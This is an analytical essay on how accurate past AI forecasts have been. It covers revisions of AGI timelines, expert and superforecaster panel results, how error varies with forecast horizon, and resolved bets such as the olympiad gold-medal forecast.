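The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The history is unusually useful because it follows the same two people for years and often gives their reasons.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
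|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates were calculated using the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported that month. In August, both men's dates moved slightly earlier again.

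Other forecasters who have published more than one date revised them in a similar pattern. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, was an exception. In 2025, the Metaculus crowd, Amodei and Wildeford moved theirs later, while Todd moved his earlier. All those who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The forecasters define AGI differently, and some changed their definitions between forecasts, so the direction of each revision is more reliable than its size.

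In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's staff made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They were responding mainly to a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

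They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

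### Where the series breaks

Part of the movement in 2026 may come from a change in what the AI Futures Project was forecasting. In August it announced that its dates would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as government intervention. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the staff had already assumed there would be none.

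A change like this can move a date considerably without any news about AI. Suppose a forecaster would spread the probability of AGI arriving evenly over the next ten years if nobody slowed it down, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays it beyond those ten years. If the forecaster ignores the slowdown, the median is five years away. If they include it, they reach 50% only after 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 71% of the ten years, so the median is 7.1 years away. Switching from the first median to the second would look like a revision of about two years. The switch came before the large November revision, so it can't explain the change since August.

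Kokotajlo's older dates show the largest fall in his record, but they are also the least certain. His median appears to have fallen from 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 in November 2020. The first two figures are rough guesses based on the probabilities he gave for 2040, and the third is for the point of no return, which could come before AGI.

Comparing forecasts from different groups can create an even larger apparent shift when nobody has changed their mind. The median forecast was 2047 in the AI Impacts survey in late 2023 and 2030 in the AI Digest survey about a year later, according to the AI Futures Project. But the AI Digest survey asked only about cognitive tasks, while AI Impacts asked about all tasks. The AI Digest sample also included far more people from the safety community, so the 17-year gap isn't evidence that anyone changed their forecast. *Artificial General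 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that even the AI Impacts surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

### Slow updating or shared news?

Lifland's record looks most like slow updating. He moved his date earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then later twice, then earlier again. If his nearly identical dates from November 2025 and January 2026 count as one forecast, he made eight revisions up to April 2026, and the correlation between each revision and the next is about 0.7.

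That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. With seven pairs of revisions, it would need to be about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The first two revisions also cover a year or more each, while most of the later ones cover a few months, so large revisions would be adjacent even if news arrived at random. Kokotajlo's revisions since 2021 show no such pattern, as only two of the four pairs go in the same direction.

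Lifland's explanations give the charge more support. In 2021 he set his date later because he thought AI safety tended to attract people who expected AGI soon. This was sensible, but a forecaster who gradually removes such an adjustment will keep moving the date earlier. In mid-2024 he moved his date three years earlier, partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. He could have taken their views into account before meeting them.

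The usual defence is that the forecasters all responded to the same surprising news. Lifland moved his timeline earlier in July 2022 after AI scored far higher on MATH and MMLU than he had expected, and the researchers moved theirs after ChatGPT and GPT-4. If AI surprised everyone several times, a run of earlier dates is no more suspicious than a coin landing heads four times in a row. Because the forecasters would have been reacting to the same news, ten who all moved earlier in 2023 would also provide little more evidence of bias than one.

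Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, which shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose the slow trend predicts a score of 40% and the fast one 80%. A forecaster who keeps moving halfway towards the fast trend will say 60%, then 70%, then 75%, and the revisions will be positively correlated. But 60% was the right average if the two trends were equally likely. We would need many similar choices between trends to know whether forecasters give the new one too little weight, and there have been only a few in AI.

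The reversals in 2025 and 2026 are evidence against a steady drift in one direction. Someone who predicted each year that dates would keep moving in the same direction as the year before would have been right in 2024 and wrong in 2025 and 2026. Kokotajlo's date in April 2026 was almost the same as in 2021. For a date to stay the same for nearly five years, there usually has to be some evidence of faster progress than expected, because the date would otherwise move later as time passed without AGI.

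Forecasts moved later in 2025 by more than a constant yearly chance of AGI would explain. Kokotajlo's date moved about three and a half years in one year. Someone who expects AGI either very soon or much later could move their date that far just because time passed without AGI, but Kokotajlo also gave other reasons, including an argument he had accepted from Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland later moved his own date from 2031 to 2033, partly because he had found errors in their forecasting model. Such errors can make a date too early or too late, so correcting them isn't evidence of a lasting bias.

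Kokotajlo and Lifland clearly influence each other, and others influence them both. Kokotajlo's revision in August 2025 followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In 2026 Redwood also came to expect faster progress, but for a partly separate reason. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI could handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's suite if the results were easy and cheap to check. The forecast had been about four times as long. Evidence like this supports the shared-news explanation better than another forecaster's change of mind does.

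The strongest sign that forecasters updated slowly in 2026 is that they based some of their revisions partly on old evidence. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of the METR time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project attributed this partly to results for new models and partly to further analysis of existing data. Nordhaus's standard requires a forecast to reflect the information already available, though forecasters can't analyse everything at once.

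The November revision could be a mistake in the opposite direction. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, so the central figure of 2 is very uncertain. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 times and AI still accounted for 80% of it, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several simple extrapolations, most of which also gave dates in 2027, but some of these depend on the same METR estimate. If progress slows in 2027, the November revision will resemble Cotra's guess of 100 hours for METR's time horizon, which was also a large revision in response to one uncertain result.

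### The same people, nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel avoids several of these problems. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Because the deadline is fixed and each panelist spreads probability over the levels, a rational forecaster's expected level should not drift predictably, whereas a median date can.

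| Group | Expected level in 2025 | Expected level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both times, so new respondents can't explain the change. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed roughly half the gap between them. Superforecasters may have been slower to accept that AI was advancing quickly, which would fit their larger underestimates of benchmark scores in Tetlock's tournament. Or both groups may have learned the same things, and superforecasters had more room to move.

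Respondents disagreed a lot about what the same news meant, which the averages don't show. Of those who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The average rose partly because slightly more people made large upward revisions than large downward ones.

The panel has answered this question only twice, which gives one revision and no way to measure serial correlation. Its median AGI dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' forecast reaches a 50% chance of AGI only in about 2057, so a later survey that dropped it could seem to move their timeline back seven years even if the experts had not changed their minds.

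## Does the error grow or change sign with the horizon?

A forecaster who underestimates the pace of progress will miss by more the further ahead she looks. If she expects 10 points of progress a year and AI makes 15, her forecast is 5 points too low after one year and 20 points too low after four. Her forecast ratio, predicted progress divided by actual progress, is 0.67 both times because she made the same mistake about the pace. Raw errors therefore tend to grow with the horizon even when forecasters judge distant years no worse than near ones, so ratios are better for comparing accuracy across horizons.

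Among the resolved AI forecasts, neither the size nor the direction of the error changes steadily with the horizon. The type of outcome and the year the forecast was made matter more.

### The record by horizon

The table sorts the main resolved forecasts by horizon. "Under" means the forecaster underestimated progress. The last column gives the baseline in brackets. Being on the right side of "no change" is easy, so it is weak evidence of accuracy.

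| Outcome | Forecast | Error | Right side of baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Up to one year* | | | |
| Benchmarks | MATH in 2022, Hypermind | Under, ratio 0.13 | Yes (no change) |
| Benchmarks | 21 questions, Metaculus tournament | Under, average percentiles 65 to 77 | No baseline |
| Benchmarks | MATH in 2023, forecasts from July 2022 | −5.5 to +4.4 points | Yes (recent trend) |
| Benchmarks | Five tests in 2025, AI Digest survey | Slightly under, ratio 0.87 | Yes (no change) |
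| Benchmarks | SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025, *AI 2027* | Over, ratio 5.2 | Yes (no change) |
| Benchmarks | 50% METR time horizon in 2026, Cotra | Slightly under so far, ratio 0.93 | Yes (2019–2025 trend) |
| Revenue | Three companies in 2025, AI Digest survey | Under, ratio 0.66 | Yes (no change) |
| Adoption | AI's share of Anthropic's code, Amodei | Over, 8 to 12 months late | Yes (no change) |
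| *One to three years* | | | |
| Benchmarks | MATH in 2023, Hypermind, made in 2021 | Under, ratio 0.22 | Yes (no change) |
| Benchmarks | 11 questions, Metaculus tournament | About neutral, average percentile 47 | No baseline |
| Benchmarks | Three language tests, Tetlock's tournament | Under | Yes (no change) |
| Revenue | AI revenue in mid-2026, Aschenbrenner | Over, probably by months | Yes (no change) |
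| Adoption | Chatbots near their peak by 2024, Kokotajlo | Under, size unknown | No baseline |
| Physical tasks | A million robotaxis by 2020, Musk | Over, 5.5 years or more late | No (no change) |
| *Over three years* | | | |
| Benchmarks | MATH in 2025, Hypermind, made in 2021 | Under, ratio 0.50 | Yes (no change) |
| Language and code | Seven tasks, 2016 survey | Under, 2.2 expected and 6 achieved | No baseline |
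| Games | Seven tasks, 2016 survey | Over, 3.3 expected and 1 achieved | No baseline |
| Adoption | Chatbot users in 2026, Kokotajlo | Under, hundreds of millions against over a billion | Yes (no change) |
| Physical tasks | Three tasks, 2016 survey | Slightly over, 0.8 expected and none achieved | No baseline |

Forecasters mostly underestimated benchmark scores at all three horizons. They overestimated progress on physical tasks at both horizons that have forecasts to check. Revenue forecasts were too low at one year and too high at two, but different people made them, so this is weak evidence that the error changes sign with the horizon. The table has no revenue forecasts for more than three years ahead and no physical-task forecasts for less than a year ahead.

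Only two rows compare a forecast with a trend, and both cover a year or less, so we can't say whether directional accuracy gets worse at longer horizons. Three of the table's rows also overlap, because the same people made those forecasts for MATH on the same occasion. Prieto's regression for the Metaculus tournament was too imprecise to show whether accuracy depends on the horizon.

### Horizon or era?

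Comparing short and long horizons partly means comparing people who knew about ChatGPT with people who didn't. A forecast that looked more than three years ahead, and whose deadline has passed, must date from before December 2023. All those in the table date from 2016 or 2021, before ChatGPT. The shorter forecasts include many from 2024 to 2026, when forecasters had already seen language models improve quickly.

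The year a forecast was made seems to matter a great deal. One-year forecasts had a ratio of 0.13 for MATH in 2021 and 0.87 for the AI Digest survey's five benchmarks about three years later. That gap is twice the gap between the 2021 one-year forecast for MATH and the four-year forecast, which had a ratio of 0.50. But the benchmarks differ, and the timing of Minerva's release made the 2021 forecasters look worse.

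Nobody can change the horizon without also changing the date of the forecast or the date of the outcome. Forecasts made on different days for the same outcome rest on different information. For example, Hypermind's 2021 median forecast for the June 2023 MATH score was 48.6 points too low, while its median a year later was only 5.5 points too low. The horizon had halved by then, but forecasters had also seen Minerva's result.

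A change in the rate of progress can look like an effect of the horizon. Suppose an index of AI ability has no upper limit and has been rising by 10 points a year. At the start of 2021, a forecaster predicts that it will keep rising at that rate, gaining 10 points in one year and 40 in four.

| What happens next | Ratio after one year | Ratio after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points every year | 1.00 | 1.00 |
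| 10 points a year until 2023, then 20 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 points a year until 2023, then 5 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 points every year, plus a jump of 40 in the first year | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Her forecast is the same in every row. If progress speeds up in 2023, she seems accurate in the short run and too pessimistic in the long run, and if it slows down, she seems too optimistic in the long run. In the last row, an early jump makes her short-range forecast look much worse than her long-range one. This resembles the MATH results, where one advance came just before the first deadline and affected every later comparison.

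We would need forecasts from many starting years to separate the two explanations, so that speed-ups and slowdowns fell at different horizons. Economists have something close to this in the forecasts that Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research made between 1992 and 2023, at horizons of up to ten years. Dixon's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy* examines these and finds that the forecasts of economic growth were too high on average, by a statistically significant amount. But even that result may reflect one big surprise, the slowdown in British growth after the 2008 financial crisis. AI forecasters have perhaps ten years of usable data, which include at least one surprise as large.

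### Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, which limits how far a forecast can fall below the actual score. Suppose someone expects the top score on a test to climb from 40% to 95% in four years, but it reaches 97% after one year and stays there. When the forecast comes due, it is only two percentage points too low, although AI reached the predicted score about three years early. Benchmarks are more likely to reach their ceiling over longer horizons, so this limit makes long-range forecasts look more accurate than they were.

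On MATH, measured in points, the forecast ratio nearly quadrupled between the first year and the fourth, but it rose by only about two thirds in log odds, which allow for the ceiling on scores. Measuring the error in time also makes the long-range forecast look worse. The forecasters expected a score of 52% in June 2025, but AI had passed that level by June 2023, at least two years early.

Forecasters can look too optimistic on a test where scores have stopped rising, as they did on the reading test SQuAD 2.0 in the Metaculus tournament. Researchers may just have moved on to harder tests. Including such tests pushes the long-range average towards optimism, which could explain part of the tournament's shift from underestimates over a few months to a neutral result over 22 months.

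### Questions that resolve early

Forecasts of dates have a different problem, which is that the errors known so far may overstate the average. Levermore lists four tasks from the 2016 survey with median dates more than ten years away: winning the Putnam, proving theorems fit for top journals, writing a bestseller and translating a newly discovered language. AI can now do the first and arguably the second, so those two forecasts were at least 25 and 40 years too late. The errors for the other two aren't known yet. If AI first manages both exactly on the forecast dates, the average error for all four will be about −16 years, half the average for the first two.

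A sample of resolved long-range dates will therefore contain too many underestimates, the same distortion that Lehmann found on Metaculus.

Short-range dates have the opposite tendency. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months, so the event could come at most six months earlier than he predicted, but it could come any amount of time later. Averaging errors in years would make even unbiased forecasters appear to overestimate progress at short horizons and underestimate it at long ones. Checking every task on a single date, as Levermore did, avoids both problems.

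### Accuracy by horizon on prediction platforms

Forecasting websites have far more data, though most of it is not about AI. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (Dillon, 2021) analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, an informal site where anyone can post a question or judge the answer. Over three quarters of the predictions had horizons of less than a year, and only 3% had horizons of more than five years.

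The next table gives the average Brier score at each horizon and the score the same forecasts would have received if they had been perfectly calibrated. For instance, a calibrated forecaster who always says 90% would average 0.09. The last column applies Dillon's rough correction to a forecast of 70%.

| Horizon | Brier score | Score if calibrated | How often a "70%" event happened, by Dillon's correction |
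|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.162 | 0.138 | 64% |
| 1 to 3 years | 0.162 | 0.139 | 53% |
| 3 to 5 years | 0.149 | 0.126 | 54% |
| Over 5 years | 0.140 | 0.118 | 49% |

The longest-range forecasts had the best scores, probably because people ask easier questions about the distant future. For example, someone who gives a very low chance to the discovery of alien life within ten years will almost certainly earn a near-perfect score. An earlier analysis that Dillon cites supports this explanation. On any single question, forecasts usually improve as the deadline approaches, so the overall result is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

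The last column shows that events happened less often than people expected, and that the gap was wider beyond one year. The average score barely reflects this bias, because it hurt forecasters who gave high probabilities but helped those who gave low ones. Dillon fitted the correction to half of the data, using only people with at least 25 predictions. When he applied it to the other half, forecasts of more than a year were still not well calibrated, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

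Dillon found a similar bias in 798 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The forecasts were well calibrated within a year, but at longer horizons events happened less often than the crowd expected. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.151 within a year to 0.169 at the longest horizon.

One possible cause is that most questions ask whether something will happen, and people are reluctant to give a plausible event a very low probability when there is plenty of time for it to occur. This probably applies to AI questions of the same form, and it fits the 2021 analysis of Metaculus's AI questions, in which fewer developments happened than forecasters expected. But a question about the best score on a benchmark asks for a number, so forecasters can't overestimate the chance of a "yes". A list of "will it happen by" questions could therefore show overestimates growing with the horizon, even if the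 same people underestimated benchmark scores.

Neither site provides much evidence about horizons beyond five years. According to a comment under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, eight Metaculus questions have a forecast from five years before the outcome that can be scored. Open Philanthropy points out that older long-range forecasts are often too vague to grade. Sometimes the organisation that published the relevant statistic has stopped doing so. AI forecasts can lose the measure they depend on at much shorter horizons, as when OpenAI dropped the persuasion rating.

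### Forecasts of world politics over 25 years

Tetlock collected a small set of much longer-range forecasts decades before his tournament on threats to humanity. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, graded the forecasts after the last deadline passed in 2022.

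The bias in the table is the average probability minus the share of events that happened. The baseline uses that share as the probability for every country, though nobody could have known it at the time.

| Subject and horizon | Brier score | Baseline score | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | +2 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 | +6 |
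| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.09 | −3 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.11 | −1 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.17 | −3 |

Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Forecasters expected slightly too many new nuclear powers and slightly too few border changes, and neither error grew steadily from 5 to 25 years. Similarly, in the AI record, the type of outcome predicts the sign of the error better than the horizon does.

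The forecasters' success against the baseline probably doesn't carry over to AI. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and have known causes, to give people a fair chance. A specialist in 1997 could see which countries had nuclear programmes, but a researcher in 2016 could not look up which tasks a language model would learn. The study was also small and hurried, with about a minute for each country. Participants could answer only in steps of 10%, and nearly two thirds of their answers were zero.

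They did find one habit that might affect AI forecasts. If a country has a 10% chance of building a bomb in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave a lower long-range figure than this formula implies. They seem to have stayed too close to their first answer. People who do this with AI will underestimate the probability of distant advances, which is the opposite of the bias on PredictionBook. However, the formula assumes constant risk over time, which few people expect of AI.

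### Is AI always about 20 years away?

The best-known claim about long-range AI forecasts is that they always put human-level AI about 20 years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The earliest were from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, for instance by taking the middle of a range. Of the 95 dates, 34 were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

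The paper also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert" recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. When Armstrong redid the count with predictors sorted by field, 36% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The original count had put the same share in a ten-year window, so the clustering now looks weaker.

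AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* omits duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries from the collection, which leaves 65 predictions. People before and after 2000 predicted that AI was a similar number of years away, which gives the claim some support. The six predictions from before 1980 were an exception, since all of them named dates closer than the whole set's median of 30 years. Public statements also gave dates roughly ten years earlier than surveys of similar people did, perhaps because people with exciting views are more eager to announce them.

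These studies measure how far ahead people place AI, not how wrong they are. Half of the original dates fall in 2030 or later. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had resolved by then had overestimated progress. Similarly, any forecast for the 2040s that resolves before its date must have underestimated progress.

Only some later surveys fit the 20-year pattern. The researchers' date for human-level AI was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI 24 years away and its superforecasters 21, assuming that it arrives this century. But at the end of 2024 the AI Digest survey's respondents, who are closest to the safety community, put it only about five years away. Their date is one of the few in this literature that can be checked soon.

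## Do labs, academics and forecasters err in different directions?

Respondents to the AI Digest and AI Impacts surveys gave very different dates for human-level AI, but the surveys defined it differently, so the gap doesn't show that either group is biased. A fair comparison needs each group to forecast the same event, under the same terms, at about the same time.

Few questions put to more than one group have resolved. On those about AI's abilities, superforecasters, domain experts and the public mostly underestimated AI, and they differed mainly in the size of their errors. Only the leaders of AI companies have often overestimated it, and they rarely answer the same questions as the other groups.

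### The olympiad gold medal

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Just before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI had done this. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in Tetlock's 2022 tournament had given the result a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%.

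Two prominent members of the safety community, Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, had also recorded forecasts. In November 2021 they argued about how AI would progress and looked for an event on which they disagreed. Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

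The terms still needed some clarification. They came from a proposed AI challenge that required developers to open-source their system before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was foolish and forecast only that the ability would exist by the end of 2025. On the page of a Manifold market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that his 8% was for an AI built before the olympiad. He accepted the July 2025 result, and the market resolved to "yes".

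The next table shows the four forecasts' scores and what they would have been if AI had failed. Lower scores are better. The scoring treats the two men's limits as exact probabilities.

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Log score | Brier score if AI had failed | Log score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
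| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 | 0.026 | 0.17 |

All four forecasts score worse than a 50% forecast would have, and their ranking would have been reversed if AI had failed. A single yes-or-no event always favours whoever gave the outcome the highest probability, whether or not they had good reasons. When the Manifold market opened in early 2022, a trader bet its price down from 58% to 40% and called the trade "a steal". Judged by this event alone, the few people who had set the 58% price were better forecasters than anyone in the table.

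A single event is also weak evidence because events that good forecasters rightly consider unlikely sometimes happen. An event with a true chance of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries, and the tournament asked 172 questions. If the experts' 8.6% were exactly right, it would take nearly 60 independent questions like this one, on average, before the results favoured the experts over the superforecasters by 20 to 1.

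The outcome also depended on which problems the organisers chose. Christiano pointed out that four correct solutions out of six are sometimes enough for gold, and that some types of problem are much easier for machines than for people. With four olympiads to attempt, AI might get a set that suited it. He had put the chance of solving the hardest problem at 4%.

Metaculus forecasters were more optimistic, but their surviving forecasts were made much later. In October 2024, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* showed a 25% chance by March 2025 and a 50% chance by July 2026. A straight line between those dates gives about 30% by July 2025, and the chance for any AI must have been at least as high. In early July 2025, a list of related questions on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023) gave January 10, 2026 as the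 median date for a publicly available language model to reach gold, with only one olympiad left before then. These forecasters knew far more than people did in 2022, so their better forecasts aren't evidence of better judgement.

No lab leader seems to have published a probability for the olympiad, and there are only guesses about what academics would have said. One reader of Christiano's post thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and Christiano thought most academics in AI would probably agree with him. In the nearest survey result, from 2022, the median machine-learning researcher expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, by 2027. This suggests that researchers were less sceptical about contest mathematics than the superforecasters were.

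### One panel, the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has many more matched questions, because experts, superforecasters and the public all answer the same surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which ran in the second half of 2025 with 339 experts.

Experts and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts that had a clear direction of progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. The public usually expected less progress than experts. To check whether careless answers explained this, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

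The groups' order still changes from question to question. The next table gives median forecasts from the four surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises the fourth.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
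| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of very large data centres in 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year in which three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

Superforecasters had the lowest expectations of any group for driverless taxis but the highest for drug discovery. Calling them "more sceptical about AI" is therefore badly wrong for drug discovery.

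The panel's forecasts also provide a test of the common belief that economists doubt AI while industry staff exaggerate it. Murphy and colleagues compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on each question. They found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, which they consider similar to what chance would produce. Chance alone should produce about 20, and if the comparisons were independent, it would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time. But the panel was asked about the same quantities for several dates, so the comparisons are far from independent and the excess may not reflect real differences between the groups.

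Small differences between professions could also have gone undetected. Most of the professional groups had about 75 members. At that size, a gap as large as the one between experts and the public on driverless taxis would be statistically significant about 80% of the time, and a gap half as large just over a quarter of the time. On most questions, the panel's results therefore rule out only large differences between the professions.

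People in the same profession disagree, and we can infer much less about a forecast from the forecaster's profession than from knowing who the forecaster is. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from differences between individuals, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million prize) by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

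### What the panel got wrong so far

Nobody seems to have published accuracy scores for each group on the panel, but AI has already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts. In 2025 the median expert expected the top score on FrontierMath to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, the top score had reached 94% by September 2026, so both forecasts were too low, the public's by much more. The forecast ratio, measured in log-odds gains from the August 2025 record of 29%, is at most 0.55 for experts and 0.25 for the public.

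The panel also underestimated progress on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The leading models had each solved one of 15 problems at the time, so 14% meant solving about two. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, who is also on the panel, says the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public.

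Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

These results exaggerate the panel's bias, because the forecasts that can be settled early are mostly underestimates, as in Lehmann's work on Metaculus. Most forecasters also expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The order of the groups on FrontierMath is more certain, because the score has already passed both medians and can't fall.

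### A disputed comparison with lab leaders

Murphy and colleagues contrast their panel with the heads of leading AI companies, who they say predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In the first version of their paper, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, the one closest to some of the leaders' claims. In that scenario, AI outperforms every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

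Critics noticed that the survey asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for reality, rather than how likely each scenario was. Suppose one respondent is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist chooses it, and that otherwise none will. Both could reasonably answer 23%, but only the second thinks that most panelists might choose "rapid".

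Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. The institute replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. By early December 2025 it had corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

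After the correction, we can't use the figure to judge how likely the experts thought the lab leaders were to be right. The leaders also never answered the question. The public's average for the same scenario was 26%, slightly above the experts' 23%, although the public expected less progress on most other questions. This is another reason to give the scenario answers little weight.

### Who expected AI to solve a prize problem?

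The Millennium Prize problems allow a rough comparison between a lab leader and the head of a mathematics institute. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and might finish within a year or a year and a half. It turned out to be the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to any of the problems.

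Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The solution came from OpenAI, not DeepMind. If it holds up, Hassabis's forecast was about two months too early, because his range ended in July. In December 2024, the median machine-learning researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, which implies only about 7% by September 2026 if spread evenly over time. Todd had also given 7%, but by the end of 2027, and calls this "woefully off". He credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

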